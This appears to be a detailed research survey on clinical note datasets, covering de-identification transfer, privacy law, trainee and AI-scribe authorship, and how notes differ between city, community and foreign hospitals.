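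Some de-identification software works well on notes from hospitals where it wasn't trained. In Oxford, a model trained on Boston notes found 97.9% of names and 99.4% of phone numbers with no local training. BERT, a small language model from 2018, performed almost as well when moved between notes from Alberta and MIMIC. But Zambare and colleagues had filled both sets with invented identifiers from the same program, so the test covered a new style of writing but not new formats for names and numbers. When they changed the invented identifiers to ones typical of Mandarin, Spanish, Hindi, French or Bengali speakers, the recall of BERT trained on MIMIC fell from 0.99 to between 0.75 and 0.83. Training on a mix of backgrounds removed nearly all of this loss, even for a background that the mix left out.

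A de-identification model can do as badly on a different type of note as on notes from a different region. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026) cites a model trained on Boston notes that found 39% of the names in a set of intensive care nursing notes, also from Boston. Simple dictionary tools found 97% of the names in the same set.

Fixing a de-identification model's errors on local notes can take little work. Hartman and colleagues moved a model from MIMIC's discharge summaries to its radiology reports, where its recall was 65.7%. Nearly all the misses were the seven-digit record number at the top of every report, and one simple rule for it raised recall to 99.4%. For nursing notes, about 100 labelled names were enough to improve on the ready-made model. At Texas Children's, Palacios and colleagues added the missed types of local identifier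 to the model's written instructions, which cut the local misses from 61 to 13 with no training. The added instructions also made the model remove more ordinary text.

Once a hospital has labelled some of its own notes, starting with a model trained elsewhere may add little. In Florida, a model trained on only 233 local notes reached a recall of 0.928, compared with 0.940 for one first trained in Boston. *Transferability of Neural Network Clinical De-identification Systems* (2021) reports a similar result for notes from the University of Washington, where starting with a Boston model raised the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) from 91.1 to 91.7.

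The equipment needed for de-identification has become much more affordable. Burkin, an independent researcher, combined fixed rules, a clinical model and a general-purpose language model on one workstation with a single graphics card. This system found 98.9% of the identifiers in the nursing notes and 95.3% in MIMIC discharge summaries where invented identifiers had replaced the removed ones. The notes do not have to leave the hospital, which matters because many hospitals do not let staff send them to cloud services. A small hospital could afford such a machine, but would still need someone to label a sample of its notes and check the results.

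### What de-identified text does to models

De-identification either removes identifying details or replaces them. MIMIC-III marks removed identifiers with bracketed placeholders, and MIMIC-IV-Note leaves a blank that doesn't indicate what is missing. Many newer tools insert surrogates, which are realistic but false names, places and numbers. *TIDE 2.0* (2026) explains that surrogates also protect patients whose details the software missed, since a reader cannot easily tell a real name from the false ones around it.

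De-identification usually involves shifting dates. Posada and colleagues moved every date in a patient's notes by the same number of days, between 3 and 90. This preserves the intervals between events, so a model can still learn that a fever began two days after surgery. But a shift of up to three months makes the season uncertain, which matters for influenza or heatstroke.

For most clinical tasks, training on surrogates seems to do little harm. Vakili, Henriksson and Dalianis (2024), in *End-to-end pseudonymization of fine-tuned clinical BERT models*, compared 300 Swedish models trained on original or altered text from Karolinska University Hospital and found no loss of performance on five clinical tasks. But the notes came from one hospital and the method used surrogates, so the result is weaker evidence about models trained on MIMIC, where identifiers are blanked out. Names of towns and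 nursing homes are common in real notes but rare in the text those models learn from.

The clear exception is de-identification itself. Vakili and colleagues describe an earlier Swedish study in which recall fell from 85% to 50% when a model trained on surrogates was tested on real identifiers. Recall fell most for places, care units and full dates. This is a problem for small hospitals, because the labelled notes they can get from elsewhere mostly contain surrogates.

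Whether placeholders or surrogates work better depends on the task. *The Text Beside the Image* (2026) reports that a model scored 0.749 at sorting passages into note sections. Placeholders lowered the score by 0.038 and surrogates by 0.072. Surrogates worked better for finding names because the software did not recognise placeholders as names.

De-identification can also make a model less accurate at extracting facts from notes. Ralevski and colleagues gave GPT-4 539 Providence notes before and after de-identification. It found 90.6% of the notes that showed current housing problems in the originals, but 81.2% in the de-identified versions, or 83.4% when the dates were left unchanged. In some notes, the software had replaced the patient's town with a medical facility or, in one case, a jail. Shifted dates made some past housing problems look current. GPT-4's answers vary a little from run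 to run, but the nine-point drop is probably too large to be explained by that variation. A hospital that tests a model on de-identified notes may therefore underestimate its accuracy on the originals, at least for questions about where and how people live.

De-identification can also remove too much. Some of the smaller language models that Kuo and colleagues tested deleted diagnoses and symptoms along with the identifiers. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025), a study of clinical information lost in this way, says that its tuned prompts and rules would probably need further tuning to work at other hospitals.

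### Rules outside the United States

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identified or identifiable person, rather than listing 18 identifiers. Vakili and colleagues explain that lawyers often take anonymisation under the GDPR to mean irreversibly removing everything that could identify someone. Notes with surrogates do not meet that standard, so they usually remain personal data, and hospitals need a legal basis to share them.

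HIPAA permits hospitals to share data for research, but the European Health Data Space, an EU regulation in force since March 2025, will require EU hospitals to make many kinds of data available through national bodies that issue permits. Researchers will work inside secure computer systems and take away only anonymous results. Most of these rules apply from 2029, so they have not yet made more notes available.

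The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and doctors there also have a common-law duty of confidentiality. Researchers in England who need identifiable notes without consent can apply to the Health Research Authority for approval. Australia's Privacy Act treats information as de-identified once it is no longer about a reasonably identifiable person, and sets no fixed list of identifiers to remove, but state laws cover most public hospitals. De-identification software still needs Australian examples, and *OpenDeID Pipeline for Unstructured Electronic Health Record Text Notes* describes a system built on Australian pathology reports, with an F1 score of about 0.94.

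### How far the law explains the shortage

HIPAA adds cost and delay, but it cannot fully explain why shared notes are scarce. MIMIC became public under HIPAA, and companies sell access to billions of de-identified notes. Providence's researchers could lawfully study its notes from both rural and urban patients. Shared notes are also scarce in countries without HIPAA. For example, Zambare and colleagues kept their 204 Alberta letters private. Those countries have their own privacy laws, so this comparison doesn't rule out privacy law in general as a cause.

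Liability probably discourages hospitals more than the wording of the rules does. A hospital that releases notes is blamed for any name left in them, while most of the benefit goes to researchers and companies elsewhere. Hartman and colleagues name uncertainty over this liability as a barrier, because no de-identification system can guarantee its performance on text it has never seen. *De-identification is not enough* (2024) shows that even models trained on de-identified notes are open to membership inference, in which someone who already has a record works out whether it was in the training data. If the training data came from a psychiatric unit, learning that a record was included reveals something private about the patient.

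Public trust also matters, because a privacy breach can make patients less frank with their doctors even if it breaks no law. A town's only hospital has more to lose from this than a research centre that patients travel to.

Large and small hospitals may have different reasons for not sharing notes. A large health system can afford to prepare its notes, but it may prefer to build its own models or sell access. A small hospital has less to sell and no research office to do the work. No small hospital was asked in these studies why it does not share notes, so the importance of each reason is a matter of judgement. Cheaper de-identification software should reduce the technical cost, but a small hospital would still need a reason to take on the legal risk. Training a shared model across hospitals without moving their notes, or releasing synthetic notes, avoids part of that risk.

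## Who writes the notes: trainees, supervisors, copied text and AI scribes

Most notes available to researchers come from hospitals where trainees do much of the writing. At small community or rural hospitals, qualified clinicians usually write the notes. A model trained on trainees' notes could learn habits that are rarer elsewhere, but researchers have measured these habits far better than their effect on models.

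### How a note is made

On a teaching ward, a medical student or resident usually writes the first draft. *Writing Practices Associated With Electronic Progress Notes* (Payne, 2021) describes the routine on the general medicine wards of two University of Washington hospitals. Every patient needs a daily progress note, and interns (first-year residents) write many of these. A template fills in the medicines, vital signs and laboratory results. The intern adds the patient's recent history, the examination, and the assessment and plan, which sets out what the doctors think is wrong and what they will do about it. Writers often copy the previous day's assessment and add to it, so the note becomes a running summary of the stay. A supervising doctor then cosigns the note.

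The attending adds an attestation that confirms the resident's findings and plan, and corrects them where necessary. Madhavan, Tang and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluation of Documentation Patterns of Trainees and Supervising Physicians Using Data Mining*, studied about 25,000 resident notes from an urban teaching hospital linked to Wayne State University. In 27% of cases (6,600 of 24,443), the attestation came more than 24 hours after the resident's entry, and surgeons were slower than other attendings. The notes date from 2011 and 2012, so the share may be different now. With such delays, a model running on the ward may process a note before any attending has corrected it, while researchers who collect the same note years later get the final version.

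At a hospital without trainees, an attending, nurse practitioner or physician assistant sees the patient and writes the note alone. They don't have to show a supervisor how they reached the plan, so their notes may be shorter. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants also write notes at academic medical centres. *MedSlice* (2025), a project on splitting notes into sections, used notes by both professions and by physicians, all from academic centres. A dataset can therefore include every kind of author found at a community hospital even if none of its notes come from one.

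### Typed and copied text

The most direct comparison of authors comes from UCSF, whose record system logs whether a writer typed, copied or automatically imported each piece of text. Michael Wang and colleagues analysed 23,630 progress notes from 2016 by 460 authors in *Characterizing the Source of Text in Electronic Health Record Progress Notes* (2017). The authors were medical students, residents and hospitalists, who are doctors specialising in the care of inpatients. The hospitalists in the study provided care directly instead of supervising trainees. MedCity News gives these figures:

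| Author | Typed | Copied | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 16.2% | 49.0% | 7,053 |
| Residents | 11.8% | 51.4% | 6,720 |
| Hospitalists | 14.1% | 47.9% | 5,006 |
| All notes | 18% | 46% | – |

The bottom row shows a higher share of typed text than any of the groups, and a lower share of copied text. An average over all the notes has to fall between the highest and lowest group averages, so the overall and group figures must be different statistics. The overall figures are probably means and the group figures medians. For example, if nine notes are 10% typed and a tenth is 90% typed, the median is 10% but the mean is 18%. The team compared the groups with a rank-based test, which supports this explanation because researchers often report medians alongside such tests. Readers can compare the three groups with each other, but not with the widely quoted overall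 figure of 18%.

Multiplying these shares by the note lengths gives a rough estimate of what makes up the extra text in residents' notes. A resident typed about 790 characters per note and a hospitalist about 710, but the resident's note had about 3,450 copied characters, compared with 2,400 in the hospitalist's. In *Copy, paste, repeat*, Miller calls the differences between the groups "fairly negligible", which is fair for the percentages but less so for the length. All three groups worked at one academic centre, so the hospitalists are only a rough stand-in for doctors at a community hospital.

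Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, found a much wider gap in an intensive care unit at Oregon Health & Science University. The median resident note had 10,690 characters, compared with 1,922 for attendings, and half of the residents' text was copied, compared with 17% of the attendings'. The two groups' notes are not directly comparable, because residents do most of the documentation in that unit, and an attending's note there is probably much shorter than one by an attending who works alone. From 2017 to 2022, the copied share of residents' notes rose from 42% to 56%, and the typed share fell from 18% to 9%.

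Experienced staff copy a lot too. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, searched 104 million notes from the University of Pennsylvania's health system for runs of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record. These made up 50.1% of the text. Doctors at every level of training, nurses and therapists all repeated earlier text. The share rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020, but part of the rise may be an artefact, because the collection starts in 2015 and the method would have missed anything copied from older notes. Steinkamp and colleagues add that their health system has a high percentage of trainees, which may affect how much people copy.

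They also found that 45.9% of the repeated text came from a note by a different author, so the name on a note doesn't reliably show who wrote its text. An attending's note may include a resident's sentences, which makes it hard to study attendings' and residents' writing separately.

### Errors and quality

Copied text can be out of date. Grattan and colleagues had one reviewer check the copied passages in 173 resident notes against sources such as orders, test results and drug administration records. The reviewer found 521 errors, with at least one in 86% of the notes. Most were omissions, such as a plan that left out an antibiotic the patient was receiving. In another case, the note said doctors were withholding quetiapine, an antipsychotic, while the patient was still getting it. Nobody checked the attendings' notes this way, so the count doesn't show that trainees make more of these errors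 than attendings do.

At the University of Washington, Payne found that trainees' notes resembled the previous day's note more closely than attendings' notes did, but even attendings' notes were more than 50% similar to it. Physician reviewers judged that copying created some clinical risk in 23 of 88 pairs of consecutive notes, though the risk was usually minimal. In one pair, the plan still included an MRI scan that the patient had already had. A model given only the plan would wrongly infer that the scan had not yet been done.

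Attendings rate trainees' notes lower than trainees do. In *Internal medicine progress note writing attitudes and practices*, a survey at four academic hospitals, half of the interns and residents rated their own progress notes very good or excellent, but only 15% of attendings gave trainees' notes those ratings. Attendings were also more worried about copying, with 55% saying that carrying text forward harmed critical thinking, compared with 16% of interns and 22% of residents. All three groups agreed that the notes' weakest point was a lack of brevity. The attendings did not rate other attendings' notes, so the survey can't show whether attendings write better ones.

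### What a model could learn from trainees' notes

Trainees' notes might teach a model to expect more reasoning than it will find elsewhere. They are well documented to be longer, but that doesn't mean they contain more reasoning. *Large Language Model–Based Assessment of Clinical Reasoning Documentation* (Schaye, 2025) reports clinicians' scores for residents' admission notes at NYU and the University of Cincinnati. A note got the top score for its differential diagnosis (the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms) if it named specific diagnoses and clearly prioritised them. Among notes from 2020 and 2021, 62% at NYU and 39% in Cincinnati got the top score. In smaller samples from late 2023, the figures were 35% and 48%. Residents' notes therefore vary a lot in how much reasoning they contain, between hospitals and over time. The team did not score attendings' notes for comparison.

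Template use seems to reflect hospital practice more than trainees' habits. In the Oregon unit, templated text made up 34% of residents' notes and 57% of attendings'. Repeated errors are well documented in trainees' notes, but there are no comparable figures for attendings on either errors or reasoning.

Teaching hospitals also get new residents every year, so a model's training notes could go out of date sooner. The evidence on this is thin. Madhavan and colleagues found no significant change over the academic year in the time of day when residents wrote their notes, but they did not study the wording. Turnover may even help a model. Payne's 4,938 notes had 418 authors, or about 12 notes each, so a model trained on them would see many personal styles, whereas one trained at a hospital with five doctors could learn the quirks of each.

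No published study appears to have isolated the note writer's level of training as a cause of models transferring poorly between hospitals. *Deep Learning Models to Predict Diagnostic and Billing Codes*, a study of family medicine notes, suggests that differences between trainees' and attendings' notes may have affected its models, but does not test this.

The closest evidence compares notes by clinicians in different specialties. Xie, Terman and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization of finetuned transformer language models to new clinical contexts*, trained models on 700 notes by epilepsy specialists at the University of Pennsylvania. One task was to decide whether a patient was free of seizures, still having them, or impossible to classify from the note. On this task, the models' agreement with human readers fell by 0.17 on notes by other neurologists at the same institution, and by another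 0.12 on notes by clinicians outside neurology. The models were also worse at finding the passage that gave the seizure frequency or the date of the last seizure, when the note had one. On notes by epilepsy specialists at the University of Michigan, agreement on these two items fell by at most 0.02, but the models were less accurate at classifying seizure freedom.

For some tasks, then, a change of author can matter more than a change of hospital. But the clinicians in this study also wrote about different things. Human readers could not classify 35% of the notes from outside neurology, compared with 8% of the specialists' notes. The drop may reflect missing information and other medical problems as much as writing style. Specialty also differs from training level, since a resident in an epilepsy clinic may write much like the supervising specialist.

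An author's profession seems to matter a little. *Mining heterogeneous clinical notes by multi-modal latent topic model* reports that treating doctors' and nurses' notes separately gave slightly more accurate predictions of how long patients would need a ventilator.

At a hospital like UCSF, residents write the notes for some patients and hospitalists write them for others, so researchers could directly test the effect of the writer's level of training. They could train one model on each group's notes, using similar patients, and test both models at a community hospital. They would first have to account for text copied between the two groups' notes.

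### AI scribes

An AI scribe, also called ambient documentation, is software that drafts a note from the audio of a clinician's conversation with a patient. The clinician then edits and signs the note. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed a national survey in which 73% of hospitals reported using AI scribes in 2025. A hospital counts as a user even if only some of its clinicians have the software, so the share of notes drafted this way could be much lower.

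Large teaching hospitals were early users of generative AI, the broader category that includes scribes. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports that 53.9% of major teaching hospitals had it built into their record system in 2024, compared with 25.9% of non-teaching hospitals and 24.0% of critical access hospitals. Richwine and colleagues found that by 2025, critical access hospitals were about as likely as others to use generative AI, after adjusting for differences such as size and ownership. Belonging to a larger health system and using Epic, the leading record system, each raised the likelihood by 16 to 20 percentage points.

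Small hospitals may struggle to find out how AI scribes change their notes. *Selecting, Scaling, and Measuring the Value of Ambient AI*, a study in a nonacademic health system, says such systems typically lack the resources to evaluate how these tools will perform for them.

The effect of AI scribes on note length depends on the setting. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (Castro, McCoy and colleagues, 2026) compared about 20,000 notes from annual check-ups at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts. Notes averaged 7,932 characters when written without a scribe, 13,629 when drafted by AI and 16,252 when written by human scribes. In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, emergency notes were 690 characters shorter with AI, after adjustment for factors such as how ill the patients were. The review *Ambient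 Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes the evidence on note quality as mixed.

In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, AI notes were longer in most sections but recorded fewer symptom variables. The software often failed to summarise the physical examination because the doctor had not described the findings aloud in enough detail.

Scribes can also change how the text relates to the diagnosis, which affects a model more than note length does. Castro and colleagues used GPT-4o to score the psychiatric symptoms described in each note, and AI-drafted notes scored higher than the others in all six categories. But patients' average score on a standard depression questionnaire was the same in every group, and 9% of the AI-scribed visits had a depression code, compared with 12% of visits without a scribe. A model that learned from older notes how many symptoms usually go with a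 diagnosis could overestimate depression in AI-drafted notes. The study was not randomised, and patients in the AI group were slightly less likely to have had a depression code before.

AI scribes also change the vocabulary of notes. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) compares 71,173 sections of AI drafts with the final versions. The drafts often used everyday phrases where a doctor might use a clinical term, such as "high blood pressure" for hypertension. Clinicians replaced an everyday phrase with its clinical equivalent from the study's dictionary in only 5.8% of sections. This figure excludes rewording the dictionary did not cover, but it suggests that much of the everyday language stays in the record.

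MIMIC's notes end in 2019, before AI scribes were in wide use, so they contain no AI scribe text for models to train on. If many hospitals buy the same few products, their notes could become more alike, which might make it easier to use a model trained at one hospital in another. The gap could also widen between hospitals that use AI scribes for most visits and those that rarely do.

Models are increasingly given notes that other models helped to write. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested the effect of this using the records of 300 patients from MIMIC-III. They added AI-written summaries to the records, then had another model describe the hospital stay. When the summaries made up half of the record, the description's accuracy was 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale than with the same amount of copied human text. The model that wrote the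 summaries also rated the accuracy. The drop was modest, about half the normal variation between two runs on the same record. Rewording human text with AI had no measurable effect on how closely the description matched the doctor's own, so the drop seems to come from the summaries' content rather than their style.

In a second experiment, the team added a possible diagnosis that was absent from the patient's record. The main model repeated it in 24.6% of cases when the condition often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it rarely does. When the model repeated the diagnosis, it almost always described it as possible rather than confirmed. Standard quality scores did not reveal the problem. A doctor who reviewed 24 of the cases thought that only 14 of the added diagnoses were unsupported, and the model repeated seven of those.

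These were simulated additions to old records, and real scribe notes may have different effects. *Clinical Model Autophagy*, a theoretical paper from 2026, warns that if developers keep training models on AI-written records, rare forms of disease could gradually disappear from those records. Liu and colleagues tested only one round of AI-written text and did not retrain any models on it, so their results give little evidence of how likely that is.

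## How notes differ between city teaching hospitals, community hospitals and other regions

A rural hospital's notes would differ from a city teaching hospital's even if the same doctor wrote them all, because the patients, services and record software differ. Researchers have measured some of these differences, mostly between small numbers of hospitals. A fair comparison has to use the same type of note from each hospital. In *Uncovering Variations in Clinical Notes for NLP Modeling*, Liu, Capurro and colleagues found that nursing notes in MIMIC-III average 156 words, physicians' notes 849 and discharge summaries 1,402. If one hospital shared only discharge summaries and another only nursing notes, the first hospital's notes would appear about nine times as long, even if staff at both wrote in the same way.

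### Patients, transfers and services

When a rural hospital flies an injured patient to the city, its notes cover the first hour or two. The city hospital's notes cover the surgery, intensive care and recovery, and they often start with a summary of what the first hospital found. Many of the serious injury notes used to train a model in the city are therefore written after another doctor has examined the patient. Notes also vary with the services a hospital offers. Most critical access hospitals have no labour and delivery service, so they write few notes about childbirth.

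Hospitals also treat similar patients differently. Mikkelsen (2026), in *Clinical Context Variables Collectively Rival Model Choice in Embedding-Based Retrieval*, summarises US research that found rates of surgical procedures varied four- to eightfold across 306 regions. An early study in Vermont found that differences in people's health needs could not explain such gaps. Two regions with equally ill populations can therefore produce very different numbers of operative notes. Mikkelsen argues that when practice varies, the way doctors write varies too. That is plausible, but Mikkelsen's experiment compared transcribed notes, published case reports and synthetic notes rather than different hospitals.

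There is little direct evidence of how much transfers and missing services change a hospital's notes, and the best comes from a comparison of two Australian hospitals.

### Melbourne and Latrobe

*Why Do Self-Harm Prediction Models Struggle to Generalise?* (Chen, Conway and colleagues, 2026) compares emergency triage notes from 2012 to 2017 at two public hospitals in Victoria. The Royal Melbourne Hospital is a large metropolitan hospital that takes referrals from other hospitals. Latrobe Regional Health is the main referral hospital for Gippsland, a mostly rural region.

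| | Royal Melbourne | Latrobe |
|---|---|---|
| Triage notes | 399,111 | 171,170 |
| Area served | 137 km² | 42,000 km² |
| Population served | 550,000 | 300,000 |
| Emergency mental health team | Yes | No |
| Average age of patients | 48 | 47 |
| Female patients | 48% | 52% |
| Notes that describe self-harm | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| AUPRC of the Melbourne model | 0.85 | 0.78 |

Psychology experts labelled the notes by hand as self-harm or not. An earlier team had trained a model on the Melbourne notes to detect self-harm, mainly so that health authorities could track how common it is. When Chen and colleagues ran this model at Latrobe, its AUPRC fell from 0.85 to 0.78.

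Self-harm was slightly more common at Latrobe, so a rarer outcome does not explain the fall. The patients were also similar in age and sex. Chen and colleagues therefore looked at the wording of the notes.

The model represents a note by its words and short phrases, each weighted by TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency). The weight rises with how often a term appears in the note and falls with the number of notes that contain it, so a common word like "pain" gets a low weight and a rare phrase like "razor blade" gets a high one. The team averaged these weights over all the notes at each hospital and compared the averages by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the terms have the same relative weights at both hospitals and 0 if the hospitals share no terms.

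Suppose the notes contained only two terms, "overdose" and "od". One hospital uses the full word more often, with average weights of 3 and 1, while the other uses the abbreviation more often, with weights of 1 and 3. Their cosine similarity is (3 × 1 + 1 × 3) / (√10 × √10) = 0.6, although both hospitals describe the same event.

The real similarity was 0.822 for single words, 0.628 for two-word phrases and 0.473 for three-word phrases. Some decline is normal because longer phrases can vary in more ways. Chen and colleagues give no baseline, such as the similarity between two years of notes from Melbourne, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the change of hospital.

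They also selected the terms that best identified self-harm at each hospital. Each term had to be significantly associated with the self-harm label in a chi-square test and rank in the top 5% for importance in XGBoost, a model that combines many small decision trees.

| Useful terms | Melbourne | Latrobe | At both | Share of Latrobe's terms also useful in Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 472 | 365 | 213 | 58% |
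| Two-word phrases | 701 | 460 | 156 | 34% |
| Three-word phrases | 637 | 426 | 136 | 32% |

Terms useful at both hospitals included "overdose", "suicidal" and "superficial cuts to". Phrases about a patient's circumstances, such as "recent relationship breakdown" and "recent social stressors", were useful only in Melbourne. Chen and colleagues point out that only Melbourne had a mental health team in its emergency department. Staff who work with such a team may be more likely to ask about a patient's life and write down the answer. The word "paracetamol" was useful in Melbourne in most years but never at Latrobe, perhaps because patients took different drugs or staff used a brand name.

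Police phrases stood out at Latrobe, including "biba with police" (BIBA means brought in by ambulance) and "under section 351". Section 351 is the part of Victoria's mental health law under which police can apprehend a person. A model that relies on the number 351 is using a link that holds in Victoria but is useless in any place with a different law. The word "police" on its own was useful at both hospitals, though, and "351" is also a keyword in one group of Melbourne notes.

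The team compared the notes' subjects using BERTopic, a program that groups texts by meaning even if their wording differs. It found 74 topics in Melbourne's self-harm notes and 30 in Latrobe's. Every Latrobe topic had a close match in Melbourne, but ten Melbourne topics, including hanging, psychosis and certain overdoses, had no match at Latrobe. The matching topics shared few keywords, as measured by Jaccard similarity (the share of the words in either list that appear in both). The two hospitals therefore saw broadly the same kinds of self-harm but described them in different words. The average similarity in meaning was 0.68 for topic keywords and 0.46 for full notes, so the hospitals overlapped more in broad themes than in whole notes.

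Chen and colleagues suggest that Melbourne's ten extra topics could reflect differences in case mix, transfers, templates and triage habits. Melbourne may also have more topics because it had more notes. The percentages imply about 5,600 self-harm notes in Melbourne and 2,900 at Latrobe, and this kind of program tends to find more topics in a larger collection.

The study covers two hospitals and one model, so it cannot show which of these differences caused the drop, or whether a similar drop would occur at other regional hospitals. The experts may also have labelled the two sets of notes slightly differently. The model is an older kind that counts words and phrases, so it treats "od" and "overdose" as unrelated terms. A language model that recognises that they mean the same thing might lose less accuracy at Latrobe, but Chen and colleagues did not test one.

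### Templates, forms and record software

Hospitals with the same owner and software can still use different note templates. *Standardization of Emergency Department Clinical Note Templates* describes nine emergency departments in one health system in the southeastern United States, ranging from a large academic trauma centre to critical access hospitals. All nine shared a single installation of Epic, but in late 2022 they were using six templates, and the most popular was used in only 36.5% of visits. About a fifth of visits used none of the six. There were also five tools for displaying a patient's social history.

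In January 2023, the health system made one new template the default, and over the next six months staff used it for 82% of visits. Uptake was above 75% at both academic and community sites, and the average note grew from 7,481 to 7,945 characters. Within weeks, a model trained on a hospital's 2022 notes would have been given notes in a new layout, even at that same hospital. But the change also made notes from very different hospitals more alike, at least in their headings. The study does not compare the length or content of notes by type of hospital.

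Differences between separate organisations are harder to remove. Wang, Hilsman and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of natural language processing algorithms*, installed the same natural language processing software at 13 US research sites, nine of which mainly used Epic. The team found that differences in the data were the main obstacle, even among sites with the same vendor. In Pittsburgh, Epic duplicated notes after a physician signed them. The Medical University of South Carolina lost tables and line breaks when it moved notes into its data warehouse, and the record system at the University of Alabama at Birmingham converted notes to PDF files. Problems like these added three to four weeks to the work. Many of them arise after the clinician has finished writing, so a model may receive a garbled version of a note that looks normal on the ward.

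Hospitals also set up the same product differently. Residents in San Francisco and Oregon copy a lot of text into their notes, but *Novel Note Templates to Enhance Signal and Reduce Noise in Medical Documentation* reports that staff at NYU Langone could not carry an inpatient note forward to the next day in Epic until the hospital redesigned its templates. Before then, the hospital also had no standard templates. A single organisation may also run many versions of its software. *Software is Policy* reports that the US Department of Veterans Affairs had about 130 versions of its own record system when it began to replace them with one commercial product.

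Some facts appear as sentences at one hospital and as form entries at another. *Development and assessment of a natural language processing model*, a study of housing problems in three health systems, gives "patient is not homeless", "homeless: 1" and "homeless: yes" as examples of how notes record homelessness. A model trained only on sentences may misinterpret the 1. *Quality assessment of functional status documentation in EHRs across different healthcare institutions* examined how three institutions record whether patients can manage daily activities such as washing and dressing. Two relied heavily on standard assessment forms, though in very different ways, and the third used none.

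Common names for documents would help only a little. *Evaluation of the portability of computable phenotypes with natural language processing*, based on a network of US research sites, points out that notes with the same standard name can still follow different local templates.

Coded data has this problem too. *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models* (2026) describes a model pretrained on coded records from SickKids, a children's hospital in Toronto, and tested on MIMIC, a set of records from Boston. The model's vocabulary lacked 69.8% of the terms for events in the Boston records. Yet its average AUC on 13 prediction tasks was 0.815, compared with 0.842 for models trained on the Boston data, so a large vocabulary mismatch need not cause an equally large loss of accuracy.

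### Length

The length of a note can be misleading, as two Italian emergency departments show. *eCREAM-MedCorpus* (Labruna, Bertolini and colleagues, 2026) collects all the free text that the departments produced from 2021 to 2023, about 4.2 million notes. One is at the San Giovanni Bosco hospital in Turin, a large city, and the other is at Sant'Andrea in Vercelli, a much smaller city in the same region.

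| Type of note | Turin, median words | Vercelli, median words |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's history | 43 | 4 |
| Medical visit | 36 | 11 |
| Clinical diary | 23 | 14 |
| Nursing | 20 | 11 |
| Specialist consultation | 98 | 65 |
| Radiology | 109 | 163 |
| Triage | 10 | 11 |

Triage notes are about the same length in Turin and Vercelli, but Turin's history notes are more than ten times as long. Labruna and colleagues attribute Vercelli's very short notes to the department's own practices, and the number of notes supports this. Vercelli has 2.7 times as many medical visit notes as Turin, and they contain more words in total (8.9 million against 6.9 million), so its doctors seem to write several short entries where Turin's write one long one.

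Where doctors record medicines may explain part of the gap between the hospitals' histories. Vercelli has almost exactly as many entries for medicines taken at home (143,854) as for patients' histories (143,864), which suggests that its software creates both for every visit. Turin has 179,098 histories but only 10,877 separate medicine entries, so its doctors probably list most medicines in the history. A model trained in Turin to find medicines in patients' histories would find little in Vercelli's, even though that hospital had recorded them in separate entries.

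No one seems to have published a comparison of the length of academic and community doctors' notes in US hospitals. The nearest equivalent comes from veterinary medicine. In *DeepTag* (2018), notes from a university animal hospital averaged 325 words, compared with 191 for notes from private practice. Some of the private vets recorded only abnormal findings. If doctors at a small hospital do the same, a model trained on notes that say "no chest pain" will often be given notes that don't mention chest pain at all. This is only an analogy, though, since private veterinary practices are not small hospitals.

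Any comparison between hospitals also needs notes from the same years. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* found that the median outpatient note at Oregon Health & Science University grew from 401 words in 2009 to 642 in 2018. That 60% increase is not much smaller than the gap between the two groups of vets.

### Countries and languages

American notes are unusually long. *U.S. doctors saddled with four times the amount of note taking* (White, 2018) describes an editorial in which three US doctors, using data from Epic's customers, reported that the average American note was four times as long as the average note elsewhere. *It's time to change our documentation philosophy* cites a lower estimate, that US clinicians do three times as much documentation as clinicians in other medically advanced countries. Both figures are rough averages, and foreign hospitals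 that buy an American record system such as Epic may not be typical of their countries.

Billing is the usual explanation for the extra text in US notes. From 1995, US doctors could charge more for a visit if they documented more items from a set list, which encouraged them to record normal findings and pull in data from elsewhere in the record. Foreign notes contain much less of this text. Billing rules may have created these habits, but notes did not quickly get shorter after new rules in January 2021 that were meant to reduce such text for outpatient visits. According to Healthcare Dive, an analysis of 1.7 billion outpatient notes found that average length rose from 4,628 characters in 2020 to 5,002 in 2023, although clinicians spent 11.1% less time writing. The original report, Epic Research's *Two Years After Coding Changes Sought to Decrease Documentation, Notes Remain Bloated*, covers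 384 organisations.

Some hospitals outside the United States also write long notes. *MedCT* (2025) describes notes from a large specialist hospital in Zhejiang, China, as significantly more comprehensive than those in MIMIC-IV, with social histories and daily ward records. It gives no measurements, and the comparison is unfair to the Boston hospital that supplied the MIMIC-IV notes, because the dataset's public release leaves out those parts of the record.

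The number of record systems also varies by country. *Assessing Digital Maturity of Hospitals* lists one system for Scotland, four core systems for the Netherlands and more than ten vendors for Germany. In the Australian state of Queensland, 15 hospitals share one installation of the Cerner record system, while some others still use paper. Researchers would have to scan or retype paper notes before training a model on them, so hospitals without electronic records are likely to be missing from any collection of notes.

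Translating a test into another language does not make its source notes more representative of other regions. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) presents a test for medical assistants in English and Mandarin, but all the source notes are in English and come from Beth Israel. The test's documentation warns that the results may not apply to community hospitals or to other countries' health systems.

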